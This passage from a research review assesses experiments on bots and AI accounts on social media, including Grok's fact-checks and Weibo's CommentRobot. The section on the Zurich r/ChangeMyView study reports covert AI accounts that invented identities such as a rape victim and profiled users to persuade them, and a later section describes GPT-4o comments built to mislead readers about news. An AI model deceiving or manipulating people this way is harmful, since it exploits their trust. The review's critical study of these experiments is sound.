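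The design can't show why Republicans shifted. They may have reacted against liberal arguments, or simply against seeing more politics. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the opposing side instead reduced affective polarization. The two results could both be right, because the experiments used different sources and measured different outcomes. The Facebook experiment used news outlets and measured feelings about the parties, while Bail and colleagues' bots used mainly partisan figures and their study measured views on policy.

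Payment also matters, because Bail's participants had a financial reason to keep following a bot that annoyed them, while ordinary users can remove one. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports experiments in which bots that appeared to support one party, or neither, followed randomly chosen users. It concludes that users sort themselves politically by blocking accounts that support the other party, which implies that an openly partisan AI account would lose many of the opponents it might have influenced.

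### Replies that recommended the news

In *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) used 28 Twitter bots to try to interest people in reliable news, starting in January 2023. They randomly assigned 28,457 American users who tweeted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle to a control group, to replies from bots with women's names and photographs, or to replies from bots with men's. When a treated user tweeted on one of these topics, a bot replied with a sentence from GPT-2, such as praise for a baseball pitcher the user had mentioned, along with a link to a reputable news outlet and a suggestion to follow the outlet's account. No user received more than one reply a day.

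Over two weeks the bots sent 28,211 replies, and users answered 241 of them (less than 1%). Users had followed an average of 14 news accounts beforehand. Among those who received at least one reply, the female-bot group followed 0.75 more news accounts than the control group, and the male-bot group 0.69 more. The female-bot group also liked slightly more news posts (0.04 SD). The bots had no detectable effect on how often people shared news, or on how often they liked or posted political content. The small increases were mostly among people who already tweeted about politics.

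The results for users who received replies are weaker evidence than the intention-to-treat results, which compare the groups as assigned. The researchers reweighted those users to match the control group on four measures of account size and activity, so their comparison with the control group no longer relies on random assignment alone. In the intention-to-treat results, the male-bot group followed more news accounts and the female-bot group liked more news posts, but neither group did both.

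The treatment groups also received few bot replies. About 36% of the sample didn't tweet on the chosen topics during the experiment, so no bot could have replied to them. If the three groups were equal in size, the average person in a treatment group received about one and a half replies in two weeks.

Askari and colleagues didn't survey anyone, so the effect on beliefs is unknown. Following news accounts can change beliefs in other settings. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports all three gains among people encouraged to follow such accounts. Askari's experiment also had no group that received the link and the suggestion without GPT-2's sentence, so the results can't show whether the AI-written text made any difference.

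A current model would write better replies than GPT-2 did, and the researchers think these might have had a stronger effect. But a user still has to notice a reply and care about it. Users didn't know these bots and hadn't asked for their replies, whereas Grok on X replies when a user tags it.

### Awards from a person or a bot

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, tested whether it matters that users know an account is a bot. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they selected 2,442 recent posts and comments in 12 Reddit communities on subjects such as household tips, books and personal finance. They randomly assigned each to a control group or to one of eight kinds of award, a paid badge worth $1. The award came either from an account that appeared to be a person's or from one whose message began "I'm a bot, beep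 boop". The message praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

Many recipients had evidently read the message, because they thanked the apparent person more often than the bot, and thanked the person less often when the award was a lottery prize. But no kind of award led people to post more over the next 12 hours. Recipients of lottery awards from the bot posted less than the control group (p = 0.027), wrote fewer words (p = 0.009) and used a less positive tone (p = 0.037). When an apparent person praised recipients for moral integrity, their later posts received more votes (p = 0.048).

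None of these effects on activity is well established, and the evidence that bots' lottery awards reduce activity is suggestive at best. The team had planned to correct for the number of tests but reported uncorrected values after the awards did not work as expected. Even correcting for only the eight comparisons with the control group on a single outcome would require the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.00625, and its p-value is 0.009. Oda and colleagues say that the effect of moral praise is no longer significant after correction.

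The null results are not strong evidence either. The team used a pilot test to plan for differences of about 0.3 SD between groups, and chose roughly 250 posts per group to detect them, so an award that raised activity by 0.1 SD would probably have gone undetected.

Activity fell in every group, including the control group. The researchers had picked people who had just posted, and Reddit users tend to post in bursts, so a lull usually followed. Without the control group, the researchers might have concluded that awards make people post less. Any study that compares people's activity before and after they meet a bot has the same problem, because it usually samples them while they are active.

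The team also considered having GPT-4 write a public comment to go with each award. It dropped the idea because the comments were generic and repetitive, and might have annoyed users.

### Two comments beneath a post

The best measure of how a few visible comments affect readers comes from an experiment that deliberately avoided AI text. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. They first collected real comments by paying to show posts on racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users, who left roughly 1,500 direct comments. The comments were much more hostile than the audience as a whole. In strongly Democratic areas, about 10% of the people reached reacted to a post, nearly all with a like or another supportive symbol. About 0.8% commented, and around 55% of their comments were conservative.

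For the main experiment, in March and April 2025, the researchers advertised posts on environmental justice to 1,054,015 other users. They divided these users by postcode into 18 audience groups, and Meta's testing tool randomly assigned people within each group to one of four versions of the same advertisement. One version had no visible comments, and the others had two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Software hid every new comment from other users as soon as someone posted it, so early commenters couldn't influence later readers.

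Facebook hides the comments under an advertisement until the user clicks. Before clicking, people saw only the number of comments, which the team set to 20, 30 or 40 in the versions with comments.

| Action, per 100,000 people reached | No comments | Change with supportive comments | Change with one of each | Change with opposing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any engagement | 485 | +47 | +62 | +87 |
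| Opened the post and its comments | 254 | +49 | +49 | +48 |
| Clicked the link | 228 | +3 (not significant) | +12 (not significant) | +34 |
| Reacted, commented or shared | 20 | −3 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) | +9 |

All three kinds of comment section led the same number of extra people to open the post, as one would expect if the counter alone attracted them. The content of the comments mattered only after people opened the post. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by 43%, but that was only about 24 extra actions among the roughly 265,000 people in that group. Most of these supported the post, so people were apparently defending it, like the cyclists in the earlier example who corrected a false claim about the city charge.

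Donati and Song measured attitudes in a separate survey experiment with 3,868 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Each person saw three posts, which had either no comments, two supportive comments each, or two opposing comments each. This time the comments were visible without a click.

Opposing comments moved attitudes towards the organisation and its causes by 0.12 SD in the conservative direction. The group sizes imply a margin of error of about ±0.08 SD, though the researchers' adjustments for earlier answers probably narrowed it. The share of people willing to give some of a possible lottery prize to the organisation fell by 5.3 percentage points, from 73%. Supportive comments had no significant effect on either measure. Opposing comments also led Democrats to think that fewer other participants held progressive views.

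Opposing comments therefore raised engagement with the organisation's posts on Facebook and lowered support for the organisation in the survey.

The survey had 1,189 people in the control group and 1,392 in the opposing group. If people were equally likely to be assigned to either group, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Donati and Song report that the gap existed from assignment and that the groups had similar measured traits, which makes it less worrying. The survey measured attitudes only once, soon after people had read the comments, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

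In the survey, six short comments produced a shift of 0.12 SD, as large as the combined effect on political views that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks of X's algorithm. But the survey showed the comments to every participant, while in the field only about 0.3% of people opened them. If the same shift had occurred only among those who opened them, the average across everyone reached would have been about 0.0004 SD. Comments should matter more where people come to read the discussion, as on Reddit.

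Most of the real comments gave no reasons for their position. This makes them a demanding baseline for AI-written replies, which can argue at length but would need to have more effect than two blunt sentences from strangers. The baseline rests on limited evidence, because the field experiment used only three pairs of opposing comments, though its results hardly changed when the researchers left out one post at a time. All the posts were progressive, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of conservative views.

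### Covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Only one field experiment has used recent language models to argue with people who did not know they were arguing with AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters give a "delta" to comments that change their view, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion, without surveying anyone.

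Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta wrote the comments, and the researchers checked each one before posting it. One version of the treatment produced general replies, another tailored replies to the poster, and a third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that, for the tailored version, a separate AI searched people's posting histories for clues to their age, race, gender, location and politics. The archive that Reddit later allowed moderators to release contains 1,532 comments from 1,515 discussions, so nearly every discussion received just one. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* gives a total of more than 1,700.

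The researchers, who remained anonymous, reported their results in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). According to PC Gamer, its main finding was that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. *How Far Did They Go?*, the analysis of the released comments, cites publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account.

The comparison with people is weak because the researchers wrote no human comments of their own and had to compare the AI with whatever ordinary users chose to write. Many comments on such a forum are jokes, questions or single sentences. If thirty people answer a post, three write a serious argument, and one of those three earns a delta, the human success rate is 3% per comment but 33% per serious argument. An AI that writes a serious argument every time and succeeds 15% of the time would look nearly five times as persuasive as people, though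 it would be less than half as persuasive as the people who wrote serious arguments.

The AI comments were all serious attempts, with a median length of 226 words, and software chose each from several drafts. The draft paper includes a check on timing, but timing is only one of the ways the AI and human comments differed. Comparing the three AI versions with each other is fairer, since the same team ran all of them in the same forum.

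A delta is also an uncertain measure of belief. It records a public concession, which may be partial or polite, by someone who had asked for counterarguments. Nobody checked later whether the new view had lasted. Forum members pointed out that some of the posters may have been bots themselves. The experiment shows that AI-written comments could earn public concessions from users who thought they were talking to people, but not how much better the AI was than people at earning them, or how such comments would affect someone scrolling past them in a feed.

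### Invented identities

Moderators also found AI accounts posing as a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

*How Far Did They Go?* measured how common this was in the released comments. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a traumatic past, in 42.9% of them. It referred to the other person's identity, such as their religion or politics, in 46.1%. About two-thirds of the comments did one or the other. A language model classified the comments, and the researchers checked 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors. Appeals to personal experience appeared in 64.7% of comments. These were presumably false too, since software has no personal experience of the kind described.

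The researchers also concluded that the AI comments appealed to authority and disagreed with the poster far more often than human comments did. They took the figures for human comments from other studies of the forum, not from human replies in the same discussions.

The false identities weakened the experiment as a test of AI. If a reader gave a delta to a supposed abuse counsellor, either the argument or the claimed profession may have persuaded them, and a human making the same false claim might have done equally well. The released archive doesn't show which version of the treatment produced each comment, so outsiders can't compare comments with and without invented identities within each version.

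### The backlash

The experiment had ended before the protest began, according to dates in the body of *How Far Did They Go?*. The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that protest stopped the experiment, and people often say the same. The moderators' announcement, which AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, calls the experiment unauthorised. Protest did remove the draft results from public view. Reddit also banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct legally as well as morally wrong.

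The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but stood by its approval of the study. It declined to block publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling users would have made the study unfeasible.

The researchers' point about feasibility is partly right, because labelling each comment would have turned the experiment into a test of labelled AI, which is a different question. But they could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they had worked with other research teams and were happy to help those who asked first. The chance that the moderators would refuse was not a good reason to avoid asking, though they might well have done so. The researchers could also have told the models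 not to invent biographies, which would have kept the AI hidden and made the results easier to interpret. Some questions can be studied without live users. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum.

Some of the harm was to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could work without that trust. The usual assessment of risk to each participant would miss this harm.

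### What users had agreed to

The Zurich experiment was extreme, but most of the others also went ahead without asking users.

| Experiment | Did users agree beforehand? | What the researchers concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Mønsted and colleagues | No | That software ran the accounts |
| Bail and colleagues | Yes | The politics of the messages |
| Askari and colleagues | No | Little: each bot's profile named the university, though its name and photograph suggested a person |
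| Oda and colleagues | No | That software ran the "human" accounts and assigned the praise at random |
| Donati and Song | No | The experiment itself, and the hiding of new comments |
| University of Zurich | No | The AI, its false identities and the profiling of users |

Ethics committees approved at least five of the six experiments, so approval doesn't explain why only one caused an outcry. Showing users two comments written by real people, or giving them a $1 award, exposes them to little they wouldn't meet anyway. Donati and Song used real comments partly because AI text would have exposed people to artificial opinions without their knowledge. The Zurich researchers went further, using people's own histories to influence them on personal and political subjects, under identities that might have led people to confide in them.

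Consent is harder to get in a public discussion than in a private feed. A poster's agreement to receive AI replies would not have covered the other people who read the discussion or answered the AI. An experiment that changes only what a volunteer sees in their own browser avoids this problem.

Researchers can also tell people about the experiment afterwards. Oda and colleagues plan a public post on Reddit that describes their experiment and lists the accounts they used. They decided against private messages because users would probably not remember one award. A public post seems adequate for a $1 award, but it would not be for someone who had discussed a personal trauma with an invented survivor.

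Platforms are also making undisclosed experiments harder to run. Six months into the experiment by Oda's team, Reddit quietly hid two of the team's "human" accounts. Askari and colleagues doubt that researchers could repeat their Twitter experiment, because the company restricted outside software after Elon Musk bought it. Covert operators face the same obstacles but don't need an ethics committee's approval or a publishable result, so they may keep running accounts that researchers can't ethically imitate.

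Asking for consent also creates problems for the research. Few users agree to take part, as Meta's 2020 project found, and people who know that a study involves AI-written posts may read everything more suspiciously. If so, experiments on volunteers would tend to underestimate the effect of covert accounts on people who suspect nothing.

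## AI accounts run by the platforms: Grok on X and CommentRobot on Weibo

Platforms also run their own AI accounts openly, on a far larger scale than the temporary bots in the previous section, most of which posed as people. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Weibo's CommentRobot is older, and there is better causal evidence on its effects, but only for engagement.

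### How each account enters the feed

Weibo launched CommentRobot in early December 2023 with little explanation. According to Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024), users were puzzled by comments from a verified account they had no connection with, and local media then revealed that it was a chatbot. In January 2024 Weibo apologised for the confusion and explained that it wanted to make ordinary users more active. The bot comments automatically on original posts of more than ten words, or when someone tags it, according to BTW Media's *Victims of Weibo's offensive and terrifying chatbot form coalition*. It once mistook a user's new wig for a headphone case and complimented her on it.

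Grok mostly replies when a user tags it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 requests and Grok's replies to them from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads. The median request came about five hours after the thread began, and Grok answered it in under three minutes.

This difference matters for causal claims, because a comparison has to account for how posts were chosen to receive AI replies. On Weibo, the platform does most of the choosing. If its software favoured posts that were already doing well, bot comments would seem to raise engagement even if they had no effect. On X, users choose, and nobody records their motives. Mei and colleagues found that 21.7% of interactions with Grok involved fact-checking, 18.9% involved a user looking for support in an argument, and 13.5% were debates with Grok itself (an interaction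 could count in several categories). A thread where people are already arguing will attract both requests to Grok and more argument, whatever Grok replies. People who ask Grok to check a claim may also already be better informed than people who don't.

### What a bot comment does to a Weibo post

In *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov studied 106,000 posts by 64,000 Weibo users in January 2024. Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025). In the same article, Lysyakov says the extra discussion was often with other people rather than the bot.

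The main comparison used only posts in which users tagged CommentRobot for the first time. The bot couldn't keep up with demand and answered about 40% of them. The researchers therefore compared users who got a comment with users who asked for one but didn't get it, which is much better than comparing the recipients with everyone else on Weibo.

The bot's choices still weren't random. A post that simply begged for a comment was about 36 percentage points more likely to get one than a post asking for the bot's opinion, and less active users were slightly more likely to get a comment. The researchers adjusted for these differences. They also compared posts by the same user, which gave slightly larger estimates.

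To account for differences they couldn't measure, they used instrumental variables, the method behind the adjusted estimates of quitting Facebook. This method needs a variable that changes a post's chance of getting a bot comment but is otherwise unrelated to how well the post does. One candidate was crowding, because the bot is less likely to answer a post when many other people are tagging it. Each extra request within a minute of the post lowered its chance of an answer by about 0.04 percentage points. If posts from crowded minutes also get fewer human comments, and crowding affects those comments only through the bot, then the drop must be due to the missing bot comments.

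The resulting estimates are positive and statistically significant but too large to believe. They imply that a bot comment multiplies a post's comments about 17-fold and its likes about 50-fold. A hundred extra requests cut the chance of a bot comment by only 4 percentage points. If a bot comment adds 23% to a post's comments, that cut should reduce the average post's comments by about 1%, but the estimates imply a drop of about 10%.

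Crowded minutes probably differ in some other way, perhaps because more posts compete for the same readers or because different people are online. The researchers argue that Weibo is too big for a few posts to compete with each other, and their results held when they excluded the quietest hours. But if crowding itself has an effect, this method can't confirm even the direction of the bot's effect. The argument therefore depends on the direct comparison and a randomised experiment.

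The researchers randomly assigned 348 active Weibo users to see posts with no comment, a human comment or a bot comment, and asked how likely they would be to like the post or comment on it. Both kinds of comment raised these ratings, and Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) reports no significant difference between them. With about 116 people per group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly ±0.26 SD, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for human comments. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and people who say they would like a post may not do so.

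The evidence suggests that a bot comment modestly increases the attention a post gets, perhaps because any comment makes a post look less ignored. The effect on likes may have been partly due to novelty, since it was about a third smaller in data from February and early March 2024, while the effect on comments persisted.

Weibo had hoped that ordinary users would post more. People who received a bot comment later wrote more posts involving the bot, but their overall posting did not increase. The posts of active users gained most from bot comments, while Weibo's software slightly favoured inactive users, so Gao recommends redirecting the comments to active users. This would raise engagement on the platform, but it would direct comments away from the people Weibo said it wanted to encourage.

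Gao and colleagues did not measure beliefs, and many of the bot's comments made few claims that a reader could believe or disbelieve. For example, when one user wrote that she was nervous about an exam, the bot told her to keep it up and said it would pray for her.

### How many people see Grok's replies

Few people see a typical Grok reply. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues sampled replies from August to November 2025, checked 35,375 of them again after 48 hours, and found a median of 20 views. The teams sampled different months in different ways, so the difference between the medians may not reflect a change in Grok's audience.

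The posts that started those threads had a median of 39,304 views. Part of the gap arises because people who tag Grok have far fewer followers than those whose threads they join, and they tend to arrive hours later, when most of the audience has moved on. The Grok account can reach many people when it starts a thread itself. A marketing video it posted in August 2025 had more than 78 million views.

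The median also does not show how unevenly views were distributed. The mean in the same data was 147 views, seven times the median. The less-viewed half of the replies, with 20 views or fewer each, can account for at most 7% of all views. A small share of replies gets most of the views, a pattern also found in covert networks. Grok posted an average of about 13,000 replies an hour during the study, so at 147 views each they would have collected roughly 46 million views a day. A typical reply gets few views, but Grok as a whole is one of the larger sources of AI-authored text on X.

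Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) measured reactions instead of views in *@GROKSET*. They gathered 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, excluded the first post of each, and compared Grok's posts with human posts in the same thread. Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer direct replies and 8.3% fewer likes. They suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity give people little reason to respond.

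At least part of the gap in replies has a simpler explanation. When a person tags Grok and gets an answer, that answer counts as a reply to the person's post. Human posts averaged 4.48 replies and Grok's 2.55, so this automatic reply could account for up to about half of the difference, and for all of it in a short thread. Questions also invite replies more than answers do.

The threads in this dataset also had unusually high engagement. Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 in the sample by Mei and colleagues, so the 37.5% figure may not apply to ordinary Grok replies, which usually get no response.

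These findings don't contradict the ones from Weibo, because the studies measured different outcomes. On Weibo, researchers measured whether a bot's comment drew more people to the post above it. On X, they measured how many people responded to the bot's own reply. People could ignore a Grok reply that still increased or reduced activity in the thread, and neither comparison would show that.

### Fact-checks on request

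Grok's most studied use is as a fact-checker. Users reply to a post with some version of "@grok is this true?" and the answer appears beneath. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to count every such request in English to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI tool with its own account on X. The news site Indicator reported a combined total for the two bots of almost 1.4 million in about six months. The February 2026 version of the paper puts the combined total at 1.67 million between February and September 2025, and the September 2026 version puts it at 1.56 million. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of interactions with the bots.

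Requests for Grok to check claims seem to have grown since 2025. That year, the most common request, "@grok is this true", appeared 447,083 times in six months, or about 75,000 a month. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected a 10% random sample of requests containing phrases such as "is this true" from January and February 2026. The sample held 47,899 requests, which implies about 240,000 a month. The 2026 search covered more phrases, so the real growth is probably less than threefold.

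Some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted rather than to get an answer. Wack and Warren used a language model to judge whether the requests were sincere, and it classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question.

The accuracy of the answers depends on the yardstick. Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of the same posts.

| Version of the paper | Posts rated | Grok agreed with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agreed with each other |
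|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

In the earlier version, Grok was significantly worse than a second professional would have been, and it did better through the developer interface than as a bot on X. In the later version, it was about as good as a second professional would have been. The professionals often disagreed among themselves, so a rate of 58% does not mean that Grok was wrong 42% of the time.

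An average doesn't show how Grok performs on the hardest cases. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its difficulty verifying claims in June 2025, when AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled war videos were circulating. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving news or conflict images, though it accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale. Readers often can't easily check Grok's answers, since only 30.4% of those in the 2026 sample named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

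Grok judged 51.4% of the posts that received a clear verdict to be true. For about half of these posts, the useful effect of a fact-check is therefore to persuade a sceptical reader to accept something accurate, rather than to debunk a false claim.

### What the fact-checks do to beliefs

The evidence on beliefs comes from a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate. The effects were about as large as those in studies of professional fact-checking, but the comparison is only approximate because those studies tested different claims on different people.

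When researchers named the model, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. Yet use of both bots on X was split by party, with Republicans much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check and Democrats more likely to ask Perplexity. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company, so people were probably reacting to him.

The reaction doesn't seem to be a general distrust of AI. In three experiments with 3,978 people, Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, found that fact-checks still worked when readers knew AI had helped produce them. On X, though, every reply from Grok carries its name, so the survey version that named the model is closest to real use, and averaging across both parties would hide the split between them.

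A persuasive fact-checker helps readers only when it is right. If each answer moves readers 10 points towards its conclusion and four answers in five are correct, the correct answers add 8 points of accuracy on average and the wrong ones subtract 2, for a net gain of 6. If readers trusted the bot more, both the gain and the loss would be larger.

Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary fact-checks in eight experiments during the last two months of the 2020 US election, surveying the same people more than once. The corrections made factual beliefs more accurate, and the gain lasted for some time but faded. They had very small effects on attitudes. If Grok's answers work like professional fact-checks, a resident in the earlier example who learns from Grok that cyclists won't pay the city's car charge would probably remember it for a while and still oppose the charge.

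### From a survey to a thread

None of the studies of live X measured beliefs. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted Grok's answers, and Bobek and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted them. The survey showed the fact-checks to every participant assigned to see them, but on X a typical thread-opening post has about 39,000 views and a typical Grok reply has 20. If a tenth of those 39,000 viewers believed something false, a reply that persuaded everyone who saw it would correct at most 20 of about 3,900 people.

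That is too pessimistic for viral posts, which can attract many requests. Each request gets its own reply, which usually has a small audience, though a few replies reach far more people.

People who read Grok's replies also differ from survey participants, so the survey estimate could be too high or too low for them. Someone who asks whether a claim is true may be more open to the answer than a stranger paid to read it. But that person already doubts the claim, so a verdict of "false" can change their belief less. People looking for support in an argument may ignore an answer they don't like. The estimate also doesn't cover the thousands who scroll past the replies.

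Grok may still change users' behaviour even if it doesn't change their minds about a particular post. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes, which are mostly written by volunteers. Zhou and Hou projected participation forward from the three months before Grok's launch. Requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings were all lower than projected. Perhaps volunteers saw less point in writing corrections once a bot could produce one in a minute. But a projection from three months of data could easily be wrong, and participation was already declining slowly. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no less likely to receive a helpful note, although their comparison can't rule out a fall in notes across the whole platform.

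If Grok is replacing volunteers, X's users are losing notes that appear more slowly than Grok's answers but are more visible. In early 2026, Grok took about a minute to answer, while the median displayed note on the same posts appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. A displayed note sits directly beneath the post, where everyone who sees the post can read it, but only 3.3% of the questioned posts ever had one.

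Grok replied to only 62% of requests in late 2025. If X chose at random which requests to skip, it could measure how Grok's replies affect belief in ordinary use by surveying the people who had asked. X doesn't currently choose at random. In October 2026, Wack and Warren noted that it was reserving replies for paying subscribers when demand was high, so a simple comparison of people with and without an answer would partly compare subscribers with everyone else.

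## Controlled tests of AI-written posts, comments and labels

In many studies, including the survey experiment on Grok's fact-checks, researchers write or choose the posts and decide who sees them. These controlled tests supply most of the evidence on how people judge text and images that they know or suspect an AI made. Researchers can use them to study questions that they can't answer on a live platform, but under conditions that people rarely encounter while scrolling.

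### What a controlled test fixes and what it distorts

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a methods paper, distinguishes survey experiments from mock feeds. In a survey experiment, participants see posts inside an online questionnaire and report how accurate each one seems or how likely they would be to share it. In a mock feed, participants use a working imitation of a platform, so researchers can record what they click, like or share.

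*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* reports a survey experiment based on six real posts from before 2020, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. Two models rewrote each post under four sets of instructions, one of which asked for a post that did not sound like AI. Participants rated the posts one at a time. The researchers knew which posts were AI rewrites, so detection errors could not affect the comparison, and every rewrite had an original on the same subject. Few field studies have either advantage.

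Mock feeds let researchers control the other users too. For *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), researchers recruited people to try a new social network, Spark Social, which they downloaded as a phone app. GPT-4 Turbo ran the other accounts, so the researchers could set each account's occupation or politics. Participants believed the accounts belonged to people.

The largest distortion is forced attention, because participants have to get past each post to finish the questionnaire. Donati and Song could show comments to survey participants, but the same comments went mostly unopened on Facebook. Yet 86% of the survey participants said they read comments on social media at least sometimes. Someone who often reads comments may still ignore those under a particular advertisement, so what people say about their habits is a poor guide to what they do when they see a single post.

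Payment also changes how people read. Paid participants know that researchers are studying them, and most studies drop anyone who fails an attention check. This keeps careless answers out of the data but also removes the people who behave most like someone half-reading a feed. Most surveys ask their questions within minutes of the reading, so researchers can't tell from them whether a change lasts.

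### AI writing tools in small discussion groups

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, built an imitation discussion forum and put 680 Americans into groups of five. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The control groups had no AI, and every other group had one of four tools:

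- a chat window for asking an AI anything
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral
- feedback on a draft comment
- suggested openings for a comment

All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 28.6 words in groups with the chat window and 18.8 in the control groups. The suggested openings spread participation more evenly within a group and made comments more likely to get a reply. People who had the chat window or the ready-made replies also became more likely to say that such tools would get them to take part in online discussions.

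Readers were less pleased. Every tool led to more "dislike" reactions, though the ready-made replies also drew more "love" reactions. Participants in groups with the chat window or suggested openings rated comments as less informative and lower in quality. Participants rated replies to their own comments lower with every tool except the ready-made replies. Møller and colleagues also report that conversation got worse after AI entered a thread, even among people who weren't using the tools. A platform that judged the tools by activity alone would have missed these effects.

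Suspicion that others were using AI could alone have lowered the ratings, so the lower ratings don't prove that the AI's text was worse. In the chat groups, only 13% to 16% of comments overlapped directly with the model's text, so readers were mostly judging other people's wording. But everyone in those groups had an AI tool and could guess that others did too. On average, they thought about 40% of the other participants were using AI, compared with 14% in the control groups. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed groups that believed others had an AI tool when nobody did.

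The effective sample is also smaller than the number of participants, because the five people in each conversation influence each other. With only about 25 groups per tool, comparisons between tools are uncertain. The researchers measured participation and the quality of the experience, so the results don't show whether anyone changed their mind about universal basic income.

### Comments that contradict the truth

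Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, tested AI comments designed to make readers misjudge the news. They showed 176 Americans a series of political stories, some true and some false, and asked whether each was real. The control group saw three human comments beneath each story. A second group also saw three comments by GPT-4o, and a third saw the human comments with a GPT-4o reply to each. The AI comments and replies always defended false stories and cast doubt on true ones.

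Both versions made participants worse at telling true stories from false ones. The accuracy of single judgments fell by about 0.25 SD, or roughly 12 percentage points if people would otherwise be right about 60% of the time. Participants' overall ability to tell the stories apart fell by 0.61 SD with AI comments and 0.73 SD with AI replies. These are largely the same effect on two scales, because a person's average over many stories varies less than a single answer, and dividing by a smaller SD gives a bigger number. The decline came mainly from stories that clashed with the participant's politics.

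AI comments also reduced people's willingness to share real news by 0.44 SD, and AI replies reduced it by 0.19 SD. Neither changed people's willingness to share false news.

These effects are much larger than the 0.12 SD shift that opposing comments produced in Donati and Song's survey, and the design probably explains part of the gap. Lu and colleagues mostly chose stories that people in a pilot test had judged correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, so participants had little besides the comments to help them decide. They told participants to review the comments carefully and presented them as the opinions of earlier participants. They also paid a bonus of five cents per correct answer to anyone who got more than 65% right, which gave participants a financial reason to treat the comments as clues that people reading a social feed don't have.

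The experiment can't show what AI added, because no group saw three extra misleading comments written by people, which might have done as much damage. The researchers told participants the right answers at the end, so the experiment couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### What labels do to belief

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act also requires them for some content. The best-known test of such labels is *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which reports two survey experiments run on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading, with either no label or one of several labels beneath it. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the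 post's claim.

On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 SD in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. The effect varied somewhat with the wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD and "Manipulated" by 0.27 SD. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

These effects were measured in attentive people. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 18% of those who agreed to take part because they did not pass two simple attention checks. Some of the rest said they hadn't noticed the label at first, although they had only one post to look at.

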